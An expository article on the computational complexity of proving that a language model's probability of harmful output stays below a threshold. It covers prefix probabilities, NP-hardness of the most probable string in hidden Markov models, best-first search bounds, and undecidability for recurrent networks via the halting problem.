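# Computational limits on proving that a language model never assigns high probability to harmful text

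## What has to be proved, and what makes a question hard

A language model takes a text and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A chatbot writes by drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating until it draws a special end-of-text token, so the same prompt can lead to many different replies. Almost every possible reply, including harmful ones, has a probability above zero, so a developer cannot prove that a model never produces harmful text. The developer might still be able to prove the weaker claim that the probability of harmful text stays below a chosen threshold τ.

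Testing alone does not prove that a model will never produce harmful text. A sample of a thousand replies will probably miss one that occurs once in a million, and the next prompt may bring out behaviour that no earlier prompt did. A proof has to cover replies that were never sampled, and the strongest kind also covers prompts that were never tried.

A proof also needs a definition of harm that a computer can apply. This is the harm test, a program that classifies a finished text as harmful or not harmful. In *BEAVER*, a verifier for language models, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) accept almost any such program, from a search for forbidden strings to a second language model acting as judge, as long as it always gives the same answer to the same text. They acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so the guarantee is relative to the test and does not cover kinds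 of harm that the test misses.

### How a text gets its probability

Take a toy model with two ordinary tokens, a and b, plus the end-of-text token. For one particular prompt, its next-token probabilities are these:

| Reply so far | a | b | end |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| any two tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its steps, the last of which is stopping. The reply "ab" has probability 0.6 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.06, and the reply "a" has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that works this way is called autoregressive. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024), a set of lecture notes, gives an example with English words, in which "The best" has probability 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.001144.

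Many papers leave out that last factor, which the notes call an error. If the model is consistent, meaning that it eventually stops with probability 1, the product without this factor is the prefix probability, which is the total probability of all texts that begin with the given string. In the toy model, the product for "a" without the last factor is 0.6, the combined probability of "a", "aa" and "ab" (0.24 + 0.30 + 0.06).

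Prefix probabilities let a search discard texts without examining each one. No text can be more probable than any of its prefixes, so once a prefix falls below τ, no single continuation of it can exceed τ. Prefixes of the same length are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. If τ is 0.1, at most nine prefixes of any given length can exceed it, however large the vocabulary.

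Computing the probability of one given text takes little compute, since it needs only one run of the model per token. The problem is hard because there are so many possible texts. The toy model has seven possible replies, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible replies of just two tokens.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the toy model's harm test classifies a reply as harmful if it ends in b, and τ is 0.1. Three replies are then harmful: "b" with probability 0.09, "ab" with 0.06 and "bb" with 0.09.

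The single-output question asks, for one fixed prompt, whether there is one harmful text with probability above τ. There is not, since the largest is 0.09. The total-harm question asks whether all harmful texts together have probability above τ. They do, with 0.24. The any-prompt question asks whether there is a prompt for which one of these two questions has the answer yes, so it comes in a single-output form and a total-harm form. Let the toy model have one other prompt, under which the same three replies have probabilities 0.03, 0.04 and 0.02:

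| | Largest harmful text | All harmful texts | Single-output | Total-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.09 | 0.24 | no | yes |
| Second prompt | 0.04 | 0.09 | no | no |

On the first prompt, this model produces a harmful output about one time in four. An inspector would still pass the model if they checked only the second prompt, or if they checked both prompts but considered each output's probability separately.

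If the answer to the single-output question is yes, so is the answer to the total-harm question, because the total includes that one text. The reverse does not hold, especially for long replies. Even if a model gives each token of a 1,000-token reply a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 10^-46. Almost every long text therefore falls below any threshold a developer would plausibly choose. But there may be a vast number of ways to word the same dangerous instructions, and their probabilities could add up to more than the threshold.

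Published guarantees differ on this point. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) aim to certify that a chatbot built for one subject stays on it under any prompt, including an attacker's. Their domain certificate shows that the answer to the single-output form of the any-prompt question is no. It guarantees that L(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every forbidden text y, where L(y | x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x and ε corresponds to the threshold τ. They considered summing these limits over all forbidden texts to bound the total probability of a forbidden reply, but set the idea aside as intractable because the number of forbidden texts grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe the set precisely.

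They also give a rough idea of how small the threshold might have to be. A system that answers 10 requests a second and is allowed to fail once a year needs ε of roughly 10^-9, since it receives about 315 million requests a year. This threshold works if ε limits the total probability of harmful text. It is too loose if ε limits each text separately, because a thousand forbidden texts with probability 10^-9 each could add up to 10^-6, or about 300 failures a year.

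Wadhwa and colleagues instead address the total-harm question, one prompt at a time. Their method, BEAVER, computes sound bounds, meaning that the true probability provably lies within them. BEAVER's τ applies to the probability of an acceptable reply, so a tolerance of 5% harm is τ = 0.95 in BEAVER and τ = 0.05 in the notation used so far.

### Degrees of difficulty

The standard example of a hard problem is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether some setting of the variables makes the formula true. For example, (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) is true for two of its eight settings, one with x and z true and y false, and the other with only y true. A formula with 300 variables has about 10^90 settings, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula. "Fast" here means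 polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

Once someone finds a working setting for a SAT problem, a computer can check it quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions that, like SAT, have a short, quickly checkable proof whenever the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as SAT, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for SAT. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete.

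The single-output question has the same structure whenever replies have a bounded length and the harm test is fast. Showing the text proves a yes, because a sceptic can check it by running the harm test and multiplying the token probabilities. No single text can prove a no, which is the answer a safety claim needs.

Counting problems are harder still. A problem is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P") if it is at least as hard as counting all the settings that satisfy a formula, which for the formula above means answering 2 rather than yes. The total-harm question resembles counting because it involves a sum over all harmful texts, and finding one of them usually doesn't settle it. In the any-prompt version, even someone who has the bad prompt must still compute this sum.

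Three larger classes come up with automata and transformers:

- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Its version of SAT is a game: two players take turns to set the variables, and the question is whether the first player can always make the formula true.
- NEXPTIME resembles NP, except that the proof of a yes may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time. Here the SAT formula is itself exponentially long, and the input is a short program that generates it piece by piece.
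- EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory. Just writing down one intermediate state of the calculation may take 2^n symbols for an input of length n.

Undecidable questions are harder than all of these. No program can answer such a question correctly on every input, however much time and memory it has. The classic example is whether a given program ever stops. SAT is decidable, because trying every setting takes a long time but eventually finishes.

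Theorists have proved that NEXPTIME-hard and EXPSPACE-hard problems have no polynomial-time method. They believe the same of NP-hard problems but have not proved it. Whether SAT has a polynomial-time method is the P versus NP problem. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a 3 December post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow described the problem as still open and did not expect to live to see a proof. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), from the same blog, covers November's proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and notes that nobody knows whether the counting functions in #P have polynomial-time algorithms.

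Until recently, many researchers worked from a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. It was disproved in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm for formulas with three variables per clause. Its running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of variables, and it also counts the solutions. OpenAI had announced a similar result the day before. So "NP-hard" does not mean "needs exponential time".

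OpenAI's algorithm has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the best version of the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in any computer. Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), judged that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use.

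### A class of models and the model on the desk

All of these labels apply to classes of models. Before their proofs in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) state that a complexity claim is meaningful only if the model is part of the input. If the model, prompt, harm test and τ are all fixed, the question has a single answer. Either a one-line program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, and both run instantly, so the question cannot be undecidable or NP-hard. The developer still needs a reason to trust one program over the other, and a proof provides it.

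If a question is undecidable for a class of models, then any fixed, sound system of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check will be unable to prove the correct answer for some model in the class. Otherwise, a program could decide the question for any model by listing all the proofs in order of length until it found one that gave the answer for that model. This argument gives no reason to think that anyone has trained a model whose correct answer the system cannot prove.

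NP-hardness implies even less about a particular case. If P ≠ NP, every method is slow on some inputs, but those may be inputs nobody cares about. SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with tens of thousands of variables. *Computational Complexity* also allows that P ≠ NP could hold while solvers and neural networks do fine on the problems people actually have.

The success of SAT solvers in practice gives little reason to expect that trained language models will be easy to check. Engineers often write formulas with the solver in mind, and the formulas inherit structure from the circuits or schedules they describe. Language models are not trained to be easy to check, and a hardness theorem for a class of models leaves open whether the trained ones are among its easy or hard members. If the problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no checker can be exact, run in polynomial time and work on every model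 in the class. A practical checker must give up one of these properties or target a narrower class.

### What a finite window changes

Real models have a context window, a maximum number of tokens they can process at once. All three questions are decidable if the prompt and reply must fit into the window together, generation stops when the window is full, the harm test always returns a result, and the computer can calculate the model's probabilities exactly. A program can then list every prompt and every reply to it, run the harm test, add up the probabilities and compare the results with τ. It finishes because the lists are finite.

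Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, did this kind of enumeration for a very small model. They trained a GPT-like model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three, and recorded its next-token probabilities for every possible input. The resulting table has 14 rows, one for each string of one, two or three tokens (2 + 4 + 8), and describes the model's behaviour completely.

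The method does not scale. With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions, there are 50,000^1,000 full-length prompts, or about 10^4,699. Including shorter prompts adds almost nothing, and pairing each prompt with every reply that still fits multiplies the total by about a thousand. Even with only 17 positions, there are roughly as many prompts as atoms in the observable universe. Zekri and colleagues estimate that the corresponding table for GPT-3, a model from 2020, has about 10^9,632 non-zero entries.

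Current models are far larger in both respects. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vocabularies from 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 to 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and *You don't need long context* (2026) includes tests of the open-weight model GLM 5.2 with windows of up to a million tokens. If a model had the larger vocabulary and a million-token window, the number of possible prompts would have 5.3 million digits.

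Brute force gives only an upper limit on the running time needed, since a cleverer method might skip nearly all of the search. Theorists study whether such a method exists by letting the length limit grow with the rest of the input, because if every size were fixed, any finite search would count as constant time.

The condition that generation stops when the window is full also matters. In the setup of Zekri and colleagues, the window slides, so the model drops the oldest token when the window is full and continues generating. The number of states is still finite, but replies can be any length, so a program that lists them one by one may never finish. A harm test that runs forever on some text causes the same problem even when there are finitely many replies to check.

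## The most probable string of a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model has a finite number of internal states but can produce text of any length. Engineers first applied these models to speech recognition in the late 1960s, and biologists later used them to analyse biological sequences (Lyngsø and Pedersen, 2001, *Complexity of Comparing Hidden Markov Models*). They are much simpler than modern language models, but the single-output question is NP-hard for them even when the harm test classifies every text as harmful. In that case, the question is whether any text has a probability above τ, which can be answered by finding the most probable string, the complete text with the highest probability.

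### Two descriptions of one machine

Many of the proofs use generating automata instead of hidden Markov models. A generating automaton has a finite set of states and picks its first state at random. In each state it either stops, or writes a letter and moves to a state, possibly the same one. The probabilities of these options add up to 1.

At each step of a hidden Markov model, the current state fixes the probabilities of the next letter and, separately, the probabilities of the next state. The states are called "hidden" because a reader sees only the letters. The definition in *Probabilistic Finite-State Machines—Part II* (Vidal, Thollard and colleagues, 2005) includes a special final state where the model stops, so the model assigns probabilities to finite strings.

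Dupont, Denis and Esposito (2005) show how to convert a hidden Markov model into an automaton and vice versa. The first conversion multiplies the probability of writing a letter in a state by the probability of moving to a particular next state, which gives the automaton's probability of doing both at once. The second creates a hidden Markov model with one state for each combination of an automaton state and a letter, representing where the automaton has arrived and which letter it wrote on the way. An automaton with 10 states and 5 letters needs at most 50 such states. Neither conversion makes the machine much bigger, so a hardness proof or a fast algorithm for one kind also works for the other.

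Both machines are autoregressive models. A program finds the probability of the next letter by tracking how likely the machine is to be in each state given the text so far, and updating these probabilities after every letter. This procedure, the forward algorithm, also gives the probability of any complete string or prefix in time proportional to its length. The model is consistent if it can reach a stopping point from every state it can enter.

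### The likeliest path and the likeliest string

A path is the sequence of states that the machine goes through as it writes. Several paths can produce the same string, and the string's probability is the sum of theirs. De la Higuera and Oncina (2013), in *Computing the Most Probable String with a Probabilistic Finite State Machine*, illustrate the effect with a four-state automaton:

- In state 0, where it starts, it writes a and moves to state 1 with probability 0.9, or writes b and moves to state 3 with probability 0.1.
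- In state 1 it always writes a. It stays there with probability 0.7 and moves to state 2 with probability 0.3.
- In state 2 it also writes a. It stays there with probability 0.7 and moves to state 3 with probability 0.3.
- In state 3 it stops.

| String | Number of paths | Probability of each path | Probability of the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| aaa | 1 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| aaaa | 2 | 0.057 | 0.113 |
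| aaaaa | 3 | 0.040 | 0.119 |
| aaaaaa | 4 | 0.028 | 0.111 |

The most likely single path writes "b", but the most probable string is "aaaaa". That string has three paths because the automaton can spend its two spare steps in state 1, in state 2, or one in each. If τ is 0.11, an inspector who checked only the most likely path would find a probability of 0.1 and pass the model, although three strings are above the threshold.

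Finding the most probable path is easy. The Viterbi algorithm builds paths one letter at a time and keeps, for each state, only the most probable path that ends there. It can discard the others because any continuation would multiply the probabilities of all paths ending in that state by the same factor.

This shortcut doesn't work for finding the most probable string. After a given prefix, the machine may be in any of several states, each with some probability. Two prefixes may make different states more likely, and which prefix leads to the more probable string depends on the letters still to come. A search may therefore have to keep both, and the number of prefixes to keep can double with every letter. If no string has more than one path, the Viterbi algorithm also finds the most probable string.

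### Why finding it is NP-hard

Sima'an (1996), in *Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Disambiguation by means of Tree-Grammars*, proved an early result of this kind for grammars. A context-free grammar produces sentences by replacing symbols according to rules, and a tree grammar does the same with larger pieces of sentence structure. For both types, Sima'an showed that finding the most probable sentence in a word graph is NP-hard. A word graph lists the allowed words for each position, as a speech recogniser might when several words fit the audio. Sima'an attributed the hardness more to the probability model than to the syntax, because the search has to maximise a sum over all the ways of deriving a sentence.

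Goodman (1998) showed in the thesis *Parsing Inside-Out* that deciding whether a hidden Markov model gives some string of a given length at least a given probability is NP-complete. Casacuberta and de la Higuera proved NP-hardness for generating automata in 2000. According to de la Higuera and Oncina (2011), in *Finding the Most Probable String and the Consensus String*, the 2000 proof needs only automata without loops. An automaton without loops can never return to a state, so its strings have fewer letters than it has states. The problem is therefore hard even when every string is short.

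Goodman's proof converts a SAT formula into a hidden Markov model whose highest string probability reveals whether the formula has a solution. The earlier example, (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z), is small enough to follow by hand. It has three clauses with two alternatives each, whereas Goodman uses three alternatives per clause, since formulas with two are easy to solve. The construction goes as follows:

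1. The model writes strings of six symbols, such as 121TFT. The three digits select one alternative from each clause, in this case x, z and "not y". The three letters set x, y and z to true or false.
2. The model first picks one of six branches with equal probability. There is one branch for each alternative in each clause.
3. Each branch fixes one digit and one letter. The branch for z in the second clause always writes 2 as the second digit and T as the last letter, which makes z true. It picks the other two digits and two letters at random, with probability 1/2 for each option. Any string that this branch can write therefore gets 1/6 × 1/16 = 1/96 from it.
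4. A string can come from at most one branch per clause, because its digit for that clause selects a single alternative. Its probability is therefore at most 3/96, or 1/32. It reaches 1/32 only if its letters make the selected alternative true in every clause.

The string 121TFT has probability 1/32, or 3/96, and its letters solve the formula. The string 121TTT also sets y to true, which makes "not y" false, so the branch for the third clause cannot generate it and its probability is 2/96. If the formula had no solution, every string would be impossible to generate from at least one branch, and none could have probability above 2/96.

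So anyone who could quickly find the highest probability could also quickly tell whether the formula has a solution. Building the model takes little computation, because a formula with f clauses of three alternatives and v variables requires only about 3f(f + v) states. If the formula has a solution, the most probable string has probability 1/(3^f × 2^(v−1)).

Fixing the length also puts the problem in NP, because the probability of any proposed string can be computed in polynomial time with the forward algorithm. If the length isn't fixed, the most probable string may be too long to write down, since De la Higuera and Oncina note that its length can be exponential in the number of states.

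An automaton that writes only the letter a shows how a small machine can have a very long most probable string. From its start state it enters one of six loops with equal probability. The loops have lengths 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and the automaton stops with probability 1 in 100,000 each time it completes one. Each loop can produce only strings whose length is a multiple of its own. A string therefore gets probability from all six loops only if its length is divisible by all six numbers. The shortest such string has 30,030 letters, and it is the automaton's most probable string, although the automaton has only 42 states. Adding a loop of another prime length p would add only p states but multiply the length of this string by p, as long as the stopping probability were made small enough.

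### Approximation is hard too

The two possible answers in the worked reduction, 1/32 and 1/48, are close together, so the reduction does not show that a rough estimate is hard to compute. Lyngsø and Pedersen proved that approximating the highest probability within any constant factor is also NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate within a factor of a thousand for every model.

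*Branch-and-bound method for calculating Viterbi path in triplet Markov models* (Soop and Lember, 2025) describes a reduction from the maximum clique problem, which asks for the largest group of points in a network that are all directly connected to each other. The reduction produces a hidden Markov model whose highest string probability reveals the size of this group. Because that size is hard to approximate, the highest probability is too. For strings of length n, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of n^(1/2−ε), for any ε above zero, unless P = NP. When ε is small, this factor is close to the square root of the length.

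Lyngsø and Pedersen also proved that it is NP-hard to compute the largest difference between the probabilities that two hidden Markov models give to the same string. A developer who already trusted one model could not, in general, quickly calculate how far a second model departs from it on the string where the two differ most.

### Few prefixes can be probable

These hardness results apply when the highest probability can be extremely small. De la Higuera and Oncina found an exact algorithm that is fast when the highest probability is not that small. It relies on one fact about the prefixes of strings and another about their length.

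Suppose no prefix in a set extends another. For example, the set can contain both "ab" and "b", but not both "a" and "ab". Then, for any probability p > 0, fewer than 1/p prefixes in the set have a prefix probability above p.

This holds because no text can begin with two different members of the set. If one did, the shorter member would be the beginning of the longer one, which the choice of set rules out. The members' prefix probabilities therefore add up to at most 1. If k of them are each above p, their sum is more than kp, so kp is less than 1 and k is less than 1/p.

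For prefixes of equal length, this gives a limit of nine when p is 0.1. The general version also covers a search that has followed some prefixes further than others. The proof uses nothing specific to automata, so it also applies to a neural model's replies to one prompt.

### Probable strings are short

The prefix fact alone doesn't guarantee that a search will end, since a prefix could keep a high probability over many letters. De la Higuera and Oncina therefore prove that in an automaton with n states, a string with probability p has at most (n+1)²/p letters.

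Their proof uses loops that the automaton could have skipped. If the string w has length L, each path that writes w visits L + 1 states, counting repeats, so it visits some state at least (L+1)/n times. Sorting the paths by their most visited state gives at most n groups. The groups' probabilities add up to p, so at least one group has a total probability of at least p/n.

For any path in that group, cutting out the loop between the first visit to its most visited state and a later visit leaves a valid path that produces a shorter string. This shortcut is at least as probable as the original path, because cutting the loop only removes factors that are at most 1. Each path has at least (L+1)/n − 1 such shortcuts.

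Two paths may lead to the same shortcut, and the proof has to avoid counting it twice. De la Higuera and Oncina show that such a shortcut is at least as probable as the two original paths together, so the count still holds. All the shortcuts write strings other than w, so their total probability and p add up to at most 1:

((L+1)/n − 1) × p/n + p ≤ 1

Rearranging this gives L ≤ n²(1−p)/p + n − 1, which is less than (n+1)²/p.

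The limit is loose. It is 210 letters for "aaaaa" in the four-state example and about 200 million for the 42-state automaton with loops, where the actual length is 30,030. But it leaves only finitely many strings to search, and it depends on the number of states being finite.

### The best-first search

The algorithm keeps a queue of prefixes and at each step examines the one with the highest upper limit on the probability of any string that begins with it. This limit is the smaller of the prefix probability and (n+1)² divided by the prefix's length.

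At each step, the algorithm takes the highest-ranked prefix from the queue, calculates its probability as a complete string, and records it if that probability is the highest so far. It then adds each possible next letter to the prefix and queues the longer prefixes whose limits are above the highest probability found. The search ends when no limit in the queue is above that probability, because no remaining string can be more probable than the best one found.

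On the four-state automaton, the search first splits the strings into those starting with "a", with prefix probability 0.9, and those starting with "b", with 0.1. It follows the a's and finds "aaa" at 0.081, "aaaa" at 0.113 and "aaaaa" at 0.119. Strings of six or more a's are less probable, but the search cannot stop there, because all the longer strings together still have a probability above 0.119. At thirteen a's the prefix probability drops to 0.102, so the search discards that prefix. Only "b" is left, and no string starting with "b" can have a probability above 0.1, so "aaaaa" is the most probable string. The search proves this by examining thirteen strings, including the empty string.

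Let p be the probability of the most probable string. A prefix is worth extending only if its limit is at least p. The length limit allows at most (n+1)²/p different lengths, and there are at most 1/p such prefixes of each length. With s letters in the alphabet, the algorithm therefore puts at most s(n+1)²/p² prefixes in the queue. The running time is polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and 1/p.

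With a small change, the method answers the single-output question for other harm tests. If the search discards a prefix only when its limit is τ or lower, and continues until the queue is empty, it finds every string with a probability above τ. There are fewer than 1/τ of these strings, and a program can run the harm test on each. The list omits harmful strings with a probability of τ or lower, so it doesn't answer the total-harm question. For some formal constraints, a program can calculate that total directly for a hidden Markov model.

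De la Higuera and Oncina's 2011 paper also includes a version based on random sampling. It draws about (8/p) × ln(2/δ) strings, where p is the probability threshold and δ is the permitted chance of error, then calculates the exact probability of each string that makes up at least p/2 of the sample. For p = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this takes about 6,100 draws. The method never reports a string whose probability is below the threshold, but it can miss one that meets it, which is the more dangerous error in a safety check because the missed string could be harmful.

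### How the search performed

De la Higuera and Oncina tested the exact search on random automata with alphabets of two to six letters. They arranged the states in levels so that the shortest possible string had a set length and a very large number of strings had nearly the same probability as the best one. Ordinary random automata would have been too easy, because their most probable string is usually empty or very short. They built 480 automata and discarded 16 because the queue grew too large.

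The Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely path, failed to give the most probable string in 63% of cases. The string it gave ranked 9.2 on average by true probability, and 277th in the worst case. The probability of the most likely path never equalled that of the most probable string, and the relative error grew as that string's probability fell.

The 63% figure comes from automata designed to have many close competitors, so it does not estimate how often the shortcut would fail on a trained model. But for any model, a path's probability can never exceed that of its string, so any error from checking only the most probable path makes the model look safer than it is.

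The search needed far fewer insertions into the queue than its proved limit. The results fit a count of about 2/p well, although nobody had proved that this would hold in general. At a probability of 10^-9, the threshold in Emde and colleagues' example of a busy chatbot, that would be about two billion insertions, compared with a proved limit of about 2 × 10^22 for an automaton with 100 states and two letters.

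### Why the hardness proofs and the algorithm are compatible

NP-hardness concerns running time relative to the length of the input. A very small probability p can be written down in little space. For example, 10^-567 takes fewer than 600 digits as a decimal, but the search takes time that depends on 1/p, which is 10^567.

The hardness proofs produce models with probabilities this small. Goodman's construction turns a satisfiable formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses into a model whose most probable string has a probability of about 10^-567. The proved limit on the search is more than 10^1,134 insertions, while trying every setting of the variables would take only about 10^90 attempts. The algorithm is therefore useless for solving SAT and doesn't contradict the theorem.

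A developer with a fixed τ can avoid these cases. The developer does not need to identify a model's most probable string if all its strings are below the threshold, and a search that discards every prefix with probability below τ takes time that depends on τ instead of p. For a fixed τ, answering the single-output question takes polynomial time in the size of the automaton, not counting the harm test. The question becomes hard when τ is part of the input and can be exponentially small.

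De la Higuera and Oncina had trouble with language for the same reason. In their preliminary tests, the most probable string of a language model tended to be extremely short and uninteresting. They estimated that with a large vocabulary, even the most probable ten-word string would typically have a probability of around 10^-30. Their algorithm could handle probabilities down to about 10^-6, so it could not find that string. Showing that the string's probability is below 10^-6 is much easier, but that settles only the single-output question.

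When the highest probability is too small for this search, an upper bound on it may still be enough. Soop and Lember use upper bounds to find the most probable sequence of a fixed length in a related class of models. Their search discards a prefix as soon as the upper bound on the probability of its best continuation falls below the probability of the best sequence found so far. In simulations, this search was clearly more efficient than trying every sequence, but no bound they tested was decisively better than the others.

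One of these bounds is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of all strings. This sum is the probability that two independent runs of the model produce the same string. A program can calculate it without listing any strings, by tracking the pair of states that the two runs are in. For the four-state automaton the bound is 0.289, which proves that no string has a probability above 0.3. Using three runs and a cube root lowers the bound to 0.201, compared with a true maximum of 0.119. Each additional run tightens the bound but multiplies the number of state combinations by the number of states, so this automaton has 16 combinations for two runs and 64 for three.

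## Recurrent language models with outputs of any length

The search for an automaton's most probable string always ends, because an automaton with finitely many states cannot give a high probability to a very long string. Recurrent neural networks, the standard neural language models before transformers, do not always have this limit. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proves that the single-output question is undecidable for a simple class of these networks, even when the harm test classifies every text as harmful and τ is as high as 0.12.

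### The model

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and carries a fixed-length list of numbers, the hidden state, from each token to the next. Each number is the value of one neuron. The networks in the proof have a single layer of neurons and rational weights. After reading a token x, the network calculates

new state = ReLU(W × old state + w_x)

where W is a table of weights, w_x is a list of numbers specific to that token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The network then gives each possible next token, including the end-of-text token, a score, which is a weighted sum of the neurons' values plus a constant. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing e^score for each token by the sum of e^score over all tokens.

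Since e^score is always positive, every finite text has a probability above zero. The text so far determines the hidden state, so each text has only one path. These models therefore don't have the difficulty that multiple paths cause in hidden Markov models.

The hidden state can store information such as the length of the text, which a neuron can count by adding 1 at every token. One of Chen and colleagues' example networks uses three such counters to write exactly 100 a's with probability close to 1.

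### A program inside the network

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, one step at a time. Any ordinary program can run on a Turing machine. The halting problem asks whether a given Turing machine ever halts, and it is undecidable.

Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. Marzouk (2020) explains the main idea in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*. Two stacks of binary symbols can replace the tape, and a single neuron can store a whole stack as a fraction in base 4. A stack that reads 1, 0, 1 from the top becomes 1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64 = 17/64. To add another 1 on top, the network divides the fraction by 4 and adds 1/4. To remove the top symbol, it multiplies the fraction by 4 and subtracts that symbol.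 The fraction is at least 1/4 if the top symbol is 1 and at most 1/12 if it is 0, and this gap lets another neuron read the symbol with simple arithmetic.

The original construction uses neurons whose values stay between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues replace each one with two ReLU neurons whose difference has the same value. Their network simulates one step of the Turing machine for each letter of the text. The difference between one pair of neurons signals halting. It is 1 at step T, when the machine halts, and 0 at every other step. If the machine never halts, the difference is always 0.

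Siegelmann and Sontag's network could keep computing after reading its input. The language models Chen and colleagues study must give next-token probabilities after every token, so they get more computing time only by writing a longer text.

### From halting to a probability

The network's alphabet has only the letter a, so there is one string of each length. Chen and colleagues add three neurons to the simulation:

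- The counter is 1 before the first letter and grows by 1 with each letter.
- The switch is 0 until the machine halts, and 1 from the next step onwards.
- The accumulator is 0 until the switch turns on, and then grows by 3 with each letter.

The score for writing another a is the counter. The score for stopping is the accumulator minus the counter. While the machine is still running after t letters, the two scores are t + 1 and −(t + 1), so the chance of stopping is 1/(1 + e^(2(t+1))). This chance shrinks very quickly:

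| Letters so far | Chance of stopping now | Probability of this string | Probability of a longer string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1192 | 0.1192 | 0.8808 |
| 1 | 0.0180 | 0.0158 | 0.8650 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0021 | 0.8628 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.8625 |

If the machine never halts, the pattern in the table continues forever. The most probable string is the empty one, with probability 0.1192, just below 0.12.

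If the machine halts at step T, the accumulator starts to grow soon afterwards. With each letter, the score for stopping then rises by 2 and the score for another "a" rises by 1. The score for stopping starts about 2T behind, so it takes roughly 2T more letters to catch up. After 3T + 5 letters the scores are equal and the chance of stopping is 1/2. Chen and colleagues print this length as 3T − 5, but their formula for the chance of stopping gives 3T + 5. The string of 3T + 5 letters has a probability of about 0.257, and they prove that it is at least 0.25 for every T. For a machine that halts after 10 steps, the most probable string has 35 letters.

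A string with probability above 0.12 therefore exists exactly when the machine halts. A program that answered the single-output question correctly for every network of this kind would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

A more specific harm test does not remove the difficulty in general. Marzouk notes that the question is still undecidable when a finite automaton defines the harmful texts, because the automaton might accept every text. The question becomes easy if the harm test accepts only a finite list of texts, because a program can then calculate the probability of each one.

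### The endless reply

When the machine never halts, the total probability of all finite strings is 0.14. With the remaining probability of 0.86, the network outputs a's forever.

A search that discards prefixes with probability below τ fails here. It has only one prefix to examine at each length, but that prefix always has a probability above 0.86, so the search can never discard it. For an automaton with n states, the limit of (n+1)²/p letters would eventually end the search. The network has no such limit because its counter and stacks can take infinitely many values.

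The search finds a string above τ if one exists. If there is none, it may run forever, and a developer who has waited a year cannot tell whether the model is safe or has a harmful string longer than any checked so far. Sampling doesn't answer this question either, because only about one sample in seven stops within a few letters, and the tester has to cut off the others at some point without knowing whether they would have ended.

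The total-harm question is undecidable for these networks too. If every text counts as harmful, the total is 0.14 when the machine never halts and 1 when it does, so a program that could compare the total with τ = 0.5 would again solve the halting problem.

### What consistency adds

Chen and colleagues' network is consistent (it stops with probability 1) exactly when the machine halts, so no program can decide consistency for every network in the class.

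If a developer already knows that a model is consistent, the single-output question is decidable. A program lists all texts in order of length and adds up their probabilities. If it finds a harmful text with probability above τ, it outputs yes. If the total exceeds 1 − τ first, it outputs no, because all the remaining texts together have probability below τ. Consistency guarantees that the total eventually exceeds 1 − τ. In the halting example with τ = 0.3, the total passes 0.7 at the string of 3T + 5 letters, and the program outputs no.

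The developer can also use the same list to compare the total probability of harmful text with τ. The combined probability of the harmful texts found so far is a lower bound on the total, and 1 minus the combined probability of the harmless texts found so far is an upper bound. As the list grows, the two bounds get as close together as the developer likes, so the comparison fails only if the total is exactly τ.

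But finding out that a model is consistent can be as hard as answering the original question. For the networks in the proof, consistency means that the machine halts, which already shows that some string has a probability above 0.12.

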